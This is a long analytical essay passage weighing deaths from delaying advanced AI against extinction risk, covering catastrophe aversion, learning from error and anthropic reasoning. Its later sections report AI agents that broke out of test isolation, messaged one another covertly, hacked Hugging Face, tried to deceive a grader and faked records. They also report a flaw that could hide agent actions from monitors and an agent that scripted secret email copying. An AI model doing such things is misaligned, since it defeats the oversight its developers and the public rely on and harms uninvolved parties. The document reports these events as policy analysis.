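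This test compares launching superintelligence now with never building it, whereas the break-even case compares launching now with launching in a year. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 per cent today and would be 15 per cent after a year of safety work. Never launching gives people 40 more years on average. Launching now gives them an expected 1,120 years, which is 80 per cent of 1,400. Waiting a year gives them about 1,180, after allowing for everyone who dies in the meantime. Launching now is therefore much better than never launching, and waiting a year is better still. The 97 per cent figure can't be used to argue against a short pause, because it applies to a permanent ban.

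The assumed lifespan matters a lot in the choice between launching now and never launching, because only a launch gives anybody the 1,400 years. It matters much less in the choice between launching now and launching next year. A patient who dies during the delay and a person whom AI kills because nobody waited both miss those extra centuries. They lose about the same amount, so counting life-years leaves the threshold close to 0.75 points.

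Suppose instead that AI cures diseases but does not stop ageing. The patients who die during the delay will mostly be old and might lose ten years each, while the victims of extinction would lose 40 on average. Counting life-years then cuts the threshold to about 0.19 points, because one death from extinction would count as much as four from the delay.

The argument for launching now over never launching is also weaker if medical progress is modest. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the acceptable risk would fall to 33 per cent. The next table applies Bostrom's formula to three lifespans. The last column repeats the calculation with Bostrom's medium discount rate, at which a person cares 3 per cent less about each successive year, and assumes constant yearly risks of death.

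| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Acceptable risk if all years count equally | Acceptable risk with a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 42 years | 5% | 2% |
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |

Discounting future years more than halves the acceptable risk, even when success would bring 1,400 years of life, because the later centuries count for almost nothing. Bostrom also considers people who value each extra year less the longer they expect to live. He notes that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss that might double the time they have left. With the moderate degree of caution he takes from health economics, and no discounting, the acceptable risk for 1,400 years of life falls only from 97 per cent to about 93.

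Bostrom's models of the best launch date do compare different delays, but they seem to overstate how many people would die during short ones. They assume a constant yearly chance of death before launch, which must be 2.5 per cent because his example of doubling it gives one in 20. The actual figure, 62 million deaths among 8.3 billion people, is about 0.75 per cent. A constant 2.5 per cent gives the right average lifespan only because it has too many young people dying early and too few old people dying later. With realistic death rates, fewer than a third as many people would die during a pause of a year or two as these models imply, so the best delay might be longer than he suggests.

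The tolerable risk is just as sensitive to assumptions when economists count wealth instead of years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) calculates how large a risk of immediate extinction a government acting in everyone's interest should accept for faster economic growth, assuming growth of 30 per cent a year and a discount rate of 3 per cent. If every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, the acceptable risk is 45 per cent. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, so that even unlimited wealth has a finite value, it is about 0.28 per cent. (The paper's text gives 0.0028 per cent, but its table shows 0.0028 as a share of one.) Changing one number, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value, therefore lowers the acceptable risk by a factor of about 160.

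### Many deaths at once

Expected deaths also don't reflect how the deaths are distributed. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) discusses an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein with three environmental problems. The first has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has an even chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Each has an expected toll of 200. Sunstein would start with the first, because losing two-thirds of the American population would be more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

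Someone who agrees with Sunstein is *catastrophe averse*. In the definition Rheinberger and Treich use, this means preferring a narrower spread of possible death tolls when the expected toll is the same. Kent thought any rational policy would be catastrophe averse. He argued that people buy insurance because they are averse to risk, and that a two in 100 million chance of killing everyone is therefore at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain.

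Most people who take part in experiments disagree with him. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people chose between such prospects. Thirteen showed a preference for the gamble with the wider spread, three showed catastrophe aversion and three were mixed. The choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people, so they may be weak evidence of how people would choose when extinction is at stake. People's choices also depend on wording. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72 per cent of people preferred saving 200 out of 600 for certain to gambling on saving them all. When the researchers described the same choice in terms of how many would die, 78 per cent preferred the gamble.

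One of the three exceptions is close to the question about faceless victims. Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, compared two prospects for a group of people. In one, exactly one person would die, but nobody yet knew who. In the other, each person ran a separate risk, and the risks added up to one expected death, so it was possible that nobody would die or that several people would. Most respondents preferred the certain loss of one life. Nobody could identify a victim in either case, so identifiability cannot explain their preference.

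Treating people fairly can conflict with avoiding large death tolls. Suppose one plan will certainly kill Anna and spare Ben, while another gives each of them an independent 50 per cent chance of dying. Both plans have an expected toll of one death, and most people would find the second fairer, but it has a one in four chance of killing both. The engineer Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that anyone who always prefers to balance individual risks in this way must also accept a greater chance of many deaths.

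A concern for equal risks counts somewhat in favour of going ahead, since a slowdown would burden patients like Maria far more than anyone else. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, Keeney and Winkler (1985) distinguish fair chances from fair outcomes. But equality can't be the only consideration, because an extinction in which everyone ran the same risk would be perfectly equal in both.

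Bereavement can also make it better for people to die together. Schelling suggested that a family of four who must fly, knowing that one of four planes is defective, should all take the same plane. Each person's chance of survival is the same either way, but if they travel together, none of them will be left to mourn the others. The American president and vice-president fly separately because the country needs one of them to survive. Extinction would leave nobody to grieve, as when the family dies together, but it would also leave nobody to carry on, which is what separate flights are meant to prevent.

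If each death in an extinction counts as twice as bad as an ordinary death, the break-even figures for a one-year delay halve, and the highest falls from 0.75 points to about 0.37. Someone who shares the attitude of most experimental subjects should raise the figures instead. Either adjustment is small compared with the effect of disagreement about medicine. The break-even figure is a hundred times higher for someone who expects AI to prevent all deaths than for someone who expects it to prevent 1 per cent of them.

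## Who could count the dead and correct the error afterwards?

The break-even figures are based on a single decision about AI that nobody revisits. But governments often notice a fatal mistake and change course, and a mistake usually kills fewer people if it can be corrected. Supporters of a slowdown think this supports their case, because a society that had slowed AI too much could speed up again, while nobody could correct an extinction.

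Societies usually correct an error in five steps: they notice the harm, count the dead, find the cause, hold somebody responsible and change the rules. The order can vary, and they often correct the error without one of the steps.

### Thalidomide and a late heart drug

The West German company Grünenthal started selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Doctors began to see babies with shortened or missing limbs, a condition so rare that most had never seen a case. In November 1961 a Hamburg paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, who had been questioning the mothers, warned the company that its drug was the likely cause. Grünenthal withdrew it from sale in West Germany later that month. The usual estimate is that thalidomide injured at least 10,000 children, many of whom died as babies, but nobody knows how many pregnancies it ended.

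Holding somebody responsible took longer. A criminal trial of Grünenthal's staff opened in 1968 and ended in 1970 without a verdict, after the company agreed to pay compensation. The US Congress acted faster, requiring manufacturers in 1962 to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe, even though thalidomide had never gone on general sale in America. All five steps happened, though not neatly, and they made later patients safer.

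The regulator of the heart drug described earlier demanded two more years of trials, during which 5,000 patients died. Doctors could notice thalidomide's harm because it caused a sudden rise in a rare injury. Delaying a drug leaves the death rate unchanged, so the first sign of the error comes when the drug goes on sale and deaths fall.

Somebody can then count the dead. Suppose that 50,000 people a year have the condition, and the trials show that the drug cuts their chance of dying within a year from 15 per cent to 10 per cent. The drug would have saved about 2,500 people a year, or 5,000 over the two years. The cause is also clear enough, because people know when the drug was ready and when the regulator approved it.

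Correction then tends to stall at the fourth step, because the regulator followed its own rules and no family can prove that the drug would have saved their father rather than the man in the next bed. The rules can still change. In 1988, AIDS activists protested at the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration without waiting for a statistician to finish counting the deaths. Four years later, the agency introduced a faster approval route for some drugs against life-threatening diseases.

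The stricter rules that followed thalidomide slowed the testing of new drugs, so legislators probably made invisible mistakes more common by correcting a visible one. That supports the complaint about unseen victims, at least for medicines.

### Three AI catastrophes

A recoverable disaster looks more like thalidomide. If an AI-assisted epidemic killed three million people, hospitals would notice within weeks. The count would be rough, judging by Covid-19. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, nearly three times the number governments had reported. Finding the cause could be even harder. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where the Covid virus came from, and they might also disagree about the origin of an epidemic that somebody designed with an AI system, especially if the designer had run the system on a private computer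 and wiped the records.

Even if investigators found the cause, nobody could pay for the damage. Jones values a life at $10 million, so three million deaths would be a loss of $30 trillion, roughly a year's economic output for the United States. A company worth $1 trillion could cover a thirtieth of that before it went bankrupt. But the survivors would still have courts, newspapers and legislatures, and they would very likely change the rules.

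In a takeover, correction might stop at any step, depending on how much freedom the AI systems allowed. The survivors might know exactly how many people had died and which laboratory had made the mistake. They might even put its directors on trial. But they could never complete the fifth step, because they could not enforce new rules on the systems in charge.

The first steps could still happen during an extinction. If an engineered disease killed everyone over several months, people would notice, count the dead for a while and perhaps work out the cause, but they would die before they could correct the error. In a faster extinction, such as the "immediate universal death" of Bostrom's simplest model, nobody would have time to notice.

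### The tragedy of the uncommons

In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener makes the fullest argument about disasters that nobody can learn from. He starts from the "tragedy of the commons", in which people who share a resource each have a reason to take too much of it, as when fishing crews empty a sea. Societies can overcome this tragedy by learning from experience to act together.

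Wiener's 2005 review of Richard Posner's *Catastrophe* and Jared Diamond's *Collapse* explains why such learning is possible. When a resource runs short, people notice the rising price or the shrinking supply and have time to respond. Governments phased out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, for example. A sudden event that kills everyone may give no such signal. People can at least examine the traces of earlier events for some dangers, such as asteroids, but not for a particle accelerator that destroys the Earth.

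The "uncommons" are these rare catastrophic risks. One of Wiener's three main reasons why societies neglect them is the *unavailability heuristic*. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall an example of something that has never happened. Another is *mass numbing*, in which concern fails to grow in line with the number of victims, as in the experiments on larger death tolls.

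His third reason is *underdeterrence*. Courts and elections discourage recklessness largely by punishing it afterwards, so they do little to deter someone whose mistake would leave no judges or voters. Deterrence also weakens well before extinction. Lipsitch and colleagues argue that decision-makers can have rational incentives to treat an unpredictable risk as less likely than it is, and they mention limited liability, under which a company's owners can lose only what they have put in. The owners of a trillion-dollar company have no financial reason to care whether an epidemic costs $1 trillion or $30 trillion.

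*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) argues that politicians also have too little incentive to consider exotic risks, because they are very unlikely to face scrutiny later for having ignored them. A minister who ignores a one-in-a-thousand danger will probably retire with her reputation intact, and if the danger does kill everyone, nobody will be left to investigate her. We can't count on ordinary caution to make up for this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes in its discussion of frontier AI that, by the standards of classical economics, people tend to buy too little insurance against unlikely but severe losses.

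Some lawyers want to punish AI companies before a catastrophe happens. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil proposes changing the law so that people can sue AI companies over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". A court could then make the company pay extra damages for the larger harm it had risked, for which nobody could ever collect. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that companies might work hard to eliminate the small failures that get them sued and do very little about the large one.

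Lawsuits can also target the wrong defendant. *Litigating Catastrophe* finds that suits over rising sea levels probably make society less fragile, while some suits over wildfires probably make it more fragile. One test it suggests is whether the defendant created the risk or was trying to reduce it.

Wiener therefore argues that the best case for taking precautions in advance is that people cannot learn from experience, rather than that they are uncertain. Regulators are uncertain about almost every new drug, but this is tolerable because they can give the drug to a few hundred volunteers, watch what happens and adjust. Uncertainty is much harder to tolerate when the event that would resolve it would also kill everyone who could learn from it.

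This principle is narrower than the one Andreessen attacks. His main example of excessive caution is nuclear power, and a reactor accident leaves people alive to investigate it. Someone could accept Wiener's argument and still agree with Andreessen that governments have been too afraid of reactors. The same person could be alarmed by AI that might escape human control but not by AI that reads X-rays.

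Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, argues that societies can handle regional and local catastrophes with a mixture of prevention and learning. He recommends studying near-misses, setting up safety boards and reviewing rules every few years. He makes an exception for risks that might end all life or civilisation, because they are too rare to learn from, too massive to arouse sympathy and too devastating for societies to wait for one to happen before acting.

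His argument has limits, some of which he acknowledges. Precautions can cause other catastrophes. In one example from his 2005 review, an attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. Slowing down AI could similarly leave people without tools they needed against a pandemic. He also notes that one can imagine more and more catastrophes as one considers less likely ones, until it becomes nearly impossible to set priorities.

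Another difficulty is that people sometimes overstate rare, dreaded risks and neglect routine ones, as Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others found in research the review cites. If AI catastrophe is such a risk, policymakers may already be giving it too much attention, as opponents of a slowdown believe. The surveys of public opinion suggest otherwise, though most predate September 2026.

AI isn't an obvious example of a rare risk, because the researchers who put the chance of extinction at 10 or 70 per cent think the danger is new rather than rare. But nobody has experience of a new danger to learn from, and that lack of experience is what matters most to Wiener about rare risks.

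### Bostrom on trial and error

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom wrote that people's attitudes to danger come from long experience of hazards such as poisonous foods, car accidents, earthquakes and influenza. These have caused harm many times, and people have learned to manage them by trial and error. With a risk to humanity's existence, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." He called the usual approach unworkable for such risks, because it means seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. People would have to foresee the danger, act before it arrived and accept the sacrifices this required.

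Bostrom separates *endurable* disasters, which victims can recover from or find ways to live with, from *terminal* ones, which annihilate or irreversibly cripple them. A ten-year global tyranny would be endurable, though he stresses that this doesn't make it acceptable. His examples of terminal outcomes include life imprisonment for an individual and permanent enslavement for a people, both of which leave the victims alive. A takeover is also terminal, even if it kills nobody, because the survivors, like a prisoner serving life, might understand the mistake but wouldn't get the chance to act differently.

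People can't learn about extinction by going through it, but they may still be able to learn something beforehand, as an engineer does when she tests a bridge with lorries before opening it to the public. Whether smaller AI failures can serve as such tests depends on whether the failure that kills everyone would resemble them.

### What survivors can learn from having survived

Humanity does have one long record, its own survival so far. Some scholars think this record is misleading in much the same way as a survey that asked people whether they had ever had a fatal accident and found that nobody had.

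Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) conclude in *Anthropic Shadow* that scientists systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would destroy all observers. Scientists estimate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars by looking at how often such events have happened, but people can look back only on a past that left somebody alive. The "shadow" in the title is the set of histories that nobody could observe.

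Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the risk of extinction is 1 per cent per century or 50 per cent per century, and humanity then survives a century. Survival had a 99 per cent chance on the first hypothesis and a 50 per cent chance on the second. Ordinary updating therefore raises the probability of the lower risk from a half to about two-thirds. After ten centuries of survival, the odds in its favour would be more than 900 to 1.

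According to the disputed claim, this update should be smaller or should not happen at all. If humanity had died out, nobody would be around to consider the two hypotheses, so anyone who considers them will find that humanity has survived, whichever is true. In the strong form of the claim, survival is not evidence for either hypothesis, and the two remain equally likely however many centuries pass.

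In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas quotes an example of this reasoning from Max Tegmark and Bostrom. Life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years, which seems to show that natural events rarely wipe out all life on a planet. Tegmark and Bostrom argued that if intelligent observers take longer than that to evolve, they will always find themselves on a planet that happened to survive. So the Earth's survival alone couldn't rule out, with 99 per cent confidence, that a typical neighbourhood in space loses all its life every thousand years.

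Thomas thinks this is a mistake. He argues that people should judge by the evidence they have, and that it doesn't matter in itself whether they could easily have had different evidence. For example, suppose a resident of the town below the dam learns in January that the dam's chance of bursting this year is either 1 per cent or 50 per cent. If she is still alive in December, she has good reason to think the right figure was 1 per cent, even though she could never have observed that she had drowned.

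Thomas accepts that survivors see an unrepresentative sample of events, but argues that the record is still a reliable guide. Suppose each large asteroid impact has a 10 per cent chance of ending all life, and a planet suffers ten impacts on average over some long period. Planets that take more hits are more likely to be dead, so those with survivors will have had only nine on average. This gives a geologist who finds nine craters a reason to suspect that the true rate is ten. But her being alive is itself evidence of a lower rate, and according to Thomas the two effects cancel out.

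Algebra confirms this for the simplest case, where impacts are random and independent. Let λ be the true average number of impacts in the period and *n* the number of craters the geologist finds.

- The chance that life survives is e^(−0.1λ).
- Given survival, the chance of finding *n* craters is proportional to λ^*n* × e^(−0.9λ).
- Multiplying the two gives λ^*n* × e^(−λ).

The last expression is the one she would have used if she had never thought about survivorship. It is highest when λ equals *n*, so nine craters are best explained by a rate of nine. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that examines a similar model, also favours the straightforward method, although its author worries that many clever people disagree.

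Thomas seems to be right, at least about people like the woman below the dam, who existed before the danger began and could have died from it. But his conclusion offers little reassurance about AI. Humanity survived for centuries when nobody had a machine capable of killing everyone, which is no evidence that building one would be safe. We also have no record of earlier superintelligences from which to estimate the risk, as geologists have with craters.

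Survival is also a slow way to tell one moderate risk from another. If the risk of extinction is 1 per cent per century, humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the next century, and if the risk is 2 per cent, it has a 98 per cent chance, so surviving is only weak evidence for the lower risk. Humanity would have to survive about 227 centuries for the evidence to favour the lower risk by ten to one, and if the true risk were 2 per cent, it would have only about a one in a hundred chance of lasting that long.

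People tend to infer too much from a period without disasters. Rendall recalls that NASA officials became increasingly casual about small flaws in the space shuttle after many successful flights, before the *Challenger* disaster of 1986. Even if each of those 24 flights had carried a 4 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of all of them succeeding would have been more than one in three. NASA could find the fault, redesign the part and fly again, but nobody could do that after an extinction.

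### Counting the patients who waited

A society that had slowed AI for too long could learn something about the toll of the delay once a cure arrived, just as statisticians could estimate how many people died because the heart drug came late.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lost his father to a rare illness in 2006. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in a 2025 interview that the illness then killed about half of its patients, and that within a few years a breakthrough let doctors cure it about 95 per cent of the time.

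On those figures, out of every 100 patients, 50 would once have died and only five would die now. If the new treatment saves everybody whom the old one would have saved, it would have rescued 45 of those 50, so a patient who died just before the breakthrough would have had about a 90 per cent chance of living. We will rarely be able to identify a victim of a late cure with more confidence than that, and we can do so here only because the cure came soon after the death and worked extremely well. If the new treatment had cut the death rate only from 50 to 40 per cent, Amodei's father would have had a one in five chance of being saved, and his son could not say that an earlier cure would probably have saved him.

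The account doesn't suggest that anybody deliberately held the research back, so it shows the harm a few years' wait can do without showing that a particular decision was wrong. The experience also didn't make Amodei oppose all delay. He has said that he gets angry when people call him a "doomer", because he knows what waiting for a cure can mean, but he was also one of the company heads who called for a slower pace in September 2026.

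The count also depends on the cure arriving. If nobody ever builds advanced AI, no new medicine appears, deaths do not fall, and statisticians have no lower death rate to compare with. The patients seem to die of incurable diseases. Their deaths would go uncounted just as surely as the deaths in an extinction, where nobody would be left to count, because the living wouldn't know which deaths AI could have prevented.

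A slowdown in one country is easier to judge than a slowdown everywhere. Wiener mentions comparison between jurisdictions as one way for regulators to learn. American critics of slow drug approval made this comparison in the 1970s, when European doctors were already prescribing heart drugs that had not reached the United States. If France slowed AI and Japan did not, French patients would soon hear about Japanese cures. The worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would allow no such comparison, so if the ban were a mistake, the best evidence of that would be missing.

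Under Bostrom's 2002 definition, a permanent ban on AI could count as an existential disaster. His category of "crunches" covers outcomes in which human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into something greater. An opponent of slowing AI could therefore argue, with some justification, that both sides risk an error that nobody will correct.

The two errors still differ, because people living under a ban could lift it. Even if they never learned how many people had died because of the ban, they could study weaker systems, argue about the evidence and change their minds. They might do none of this, since people get used to bans and some come to defend them, but they would still have the choice. Nobody would have that choice after an extinction or a takeover.

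Correcting the error does nothing for people who have already died. Bostrom classifies a person's death as terminal in the same way as human extinction, with the only difference being how many people it affects. If six million people died in each year of a mistaken slowdown, and the government took eight years to reverse it, 48 million people would be dead.

Irreversibility is therefore easy to count twice. Someone who has already counted eight billion deaths for an extinction, and perhaps the loss of all future generations, has included most of what makes it irreversible and shouldn't add a further penalty because nobody could learn from it. The chance to correct an error still belongs in the calculation because it affects what people can do next. A government that waits can still launch the system later, but it may not be able to reverse a launch.

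The value of waiting depends on what people learn in the meantime. Suppose a system is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone. Launching it at once causes about 415 million expected deaths. Suppose also that a year of research would reveal which it is, and that five more years of work would make a dangerous system safe. Even if AI would prevent every death that occurs during the delay, the year of research would add 62 million deaths and the even chance of five more years would add 155 million. The total of 217 million is roughly half the expected toll of launching at once. But if the research revealed nothing and the launch went ahead anyway, the total would be about 475 million, and the government would have done better not to wait.

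## Can smaller failures and earlier rules supply the missing correction?

Nobody could learn from human extinction afterwards, but people might learn enough from smaller failures to prevent it. A *warning shot* is a limited AI failure that reveals a danger before a larger failure occurs. Many optimists expect plenty of warning shots because they think AI will go wrong as cars and aeroplanes did, in accidents that harm some people and that others learn from. Several such failures occurred in 2026, and people still disagree about what they showed.

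### Why AI might fail gradually

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the optimists' case in detail in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. After a laboratory invents a method, somebody has to build a product from it, and firms have to reorganise their work around the product. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines.

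People introduce AI even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could only gradually test them on harder roads.

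If AI spreads this slowly, people will have time to notice failures and write rules. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour. Automated trading probably played a part, and the crash led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes "We have work to do but we're on track" about whether the world is prepared for catastrophic risks.

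Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient to failures. They oppose drastic restrictions designed for a superintelligence that nobody could control, and argue that such limits would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view gives Andreessen only limited support, because it offers reasons to expect fewer deaths from delay as well as from AI itself. If AI will change medicine only over decades, and drug testing limits how fast anyone can learn, then much of the wait for a cure has little to do with how quickly AI laboratories build new models. Slowing those laboratories would then cause fewer deaths from delayed cures than Andreessen fears.

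*AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post, objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first. A gradual start wouldn't show that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies.

### The argument that there is only one attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares raise a stronger objection in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers can practise controlling AI only on systems too weak to overpower them. Eventually they will have to use their methods on a system that could, and the methods must work the first time, because if they fail, people will no longer be in charge and can't try again. The book compares this to a space probe, which engineers can test as much as they like on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch.

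Someone who accepts this argument can also expect any number of warning shots, but they would all come from systems that could not have defeated humanity. Engineers might learn a lot about weak AI from repairing those systems and still be unprepared for strong AI.

First attempts sometimes succeed. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on the first try, two months after the crew of Apollo 10 had rehearsed almost everything except the landing and flown to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. The Moon was the same on both missions, but an AI system might act differently once it had a chance of taking control, in which case the rehearsals would be misleading.

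The argument also depends on there being a decisive moment. Bostrom models the launch of superintelligence as a single event but notes that it might be a long series of small deployments. If thousands of systems of similar strength were in use, and most of them helped people stop a rogue one, no single failure would have to be decisive. That defence would fail if the systems cooperated against their instructions, as a large group of AI systems did in July 2026.

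### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It gave AI agents, which are systems that carry out computer tasks with little supervision, a set of difficult puzzles. To solve each one, an agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a code as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests ran without many of the safeguards that protect its customers, because the company wanted to find out what the models could do.

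The agents found a way to leave one another messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

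Many of these agents had puzzles that could not be solved as set. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 puzzles, and 93 per cent of the puzzles the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents had found another way to work out the codes, but their written reasoning shows that they expected a grader to check their method, so they looked for ways to deceive the grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the attack gained them nothing.

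The breach killed nobody. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported Hugging Face's statement that five datasets were the only customer content the agents reached. The harm was far smaller than that of a recoverable disaster, and OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot".

### How well people corrected the error

OpenAI could have noticed the danger much sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know about the board or its significance. Their repairs accidentally erased the messages, the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI's alarm did not go off until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*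 (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI already had some of the missing precautions. It used software that reads agents' written reasoning and flags trouble, but had not run it on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also found that its usual set-up for customers could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test.

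These findings support Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that people can control AI by ordinary means. But OpenAI made the findings itself, after it had used hindsight to improve its monitoring.

The breach also undermines one of Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions. They expect the risks of AI to arise mainly when people deploy it, so they think the slow spread of products gives everyone time to react. But OpenAI hadn't deployed the main model behind the attack and never meant to release it, so hospitals and banks had no chance to be cautious about it. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in the test either.

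Investigators agree more about what happened than about why. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for solutions to their puzzles, and OpenAI also emphasises the search for answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding a set of answers is easier than stopping a model from trying to influence its own score.

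Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the outside investigators largely to the week of the attack. OpenAI's own response was outside their remit. The company could also remove confidential material from their report, though they said that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment except computing credits, of which they used about $400,000 worth. They had too many transcripts to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable.

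Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They admitted that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

OpenAI did change its own rules quickly. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused some training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI also began to require monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards success. For the most severe alerts, staff should now stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

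### September and afterwards

Less than a month after OpenAI published those rules, a configuration error gave another research model limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company also reportedly shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

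If AI medicine would eventually prevent every death, and the 11-day pause delayed all of it by that long, about 1.9 million more people would die. To offset those deaths in expectation, the pause would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.02 percentage points, or one in 4,400. The true toll was probably far smaller, because the pause interrupted only one company's training while other medical research continued.

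OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded by exploiting previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying fault in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but hadn't released a new version. They have now released one, which protects people who install it from attacks using the flaw.

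Optimists can also point out that OpenAI is noticing problems faster, though it may still be slow to stop them. In July, the agents used their new message board for 11 days before the alarm went off. In a lawsuit, California alleges that the company detected the September problem within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If that is true, and the alert was one of the most severe kind, OpenAI broke its own 30-minute rule within weeks of announcing it.

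On 22 October METR and Redwood disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems during a trial review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agent never ran the scripts. OpenAI suspected, but wasn't sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions.

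There is no agreed count of the failures. California says that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control but told investigators about more than 80. METR has documented 44 incidents involving several major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that AI companies and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. These figures cover different companies and kinds of event, so they can't be compared. A rising count could mean that AI systems are misbehaving more often or that people are searching harder.

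The lesson of July is therefore still in dispute. An optimist would say the company found its mistakes, told the public and repaired the damage before anybody died. A more pessimistic view is that it fixes each security flaw after its agents have exploited it, while its agents still look for flaws. The researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) lean towards the pessimistic view, since they think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

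The repairs so far probably don't show that anyone can control much stronger systems. But they did make present systems safer, and this took weeks rather than the years drug regulators needed after thalidomide.

Warning shots can also make people suspect AI when something else is at fault. In November, computer failures disrupted Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and America's aviation regulator. The Homeland Security Secretary repeated a contact's theory that superintelligence might be responsible, although he was almost certain that the failures weren't cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports ordinary explanations, including a router installation at the regulator and a software bug at the bank. A few false alarms like this could make officials slower to believe a real warning.

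A more serious worry is that the next group of agents might leave less evidence. Investigators could reconstruct what happened in July because the agents had written down so much of their reasoning. But the agents were also researching ways to fake their records to fool the grader, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts the outsiders evaluated contained small fakes. If later agents used the same methods to deceive human investigators, people might never learn that a warning shot had occurred.

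### Making companies pay for near misses

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that careless testing had endangered the public. OpenAI said the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet tested the allegations.

California is seeking a court order and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, although a court might find many violations in a single incident. Either way, the total would depend on the number of violations rather than on how much worse they could have been.

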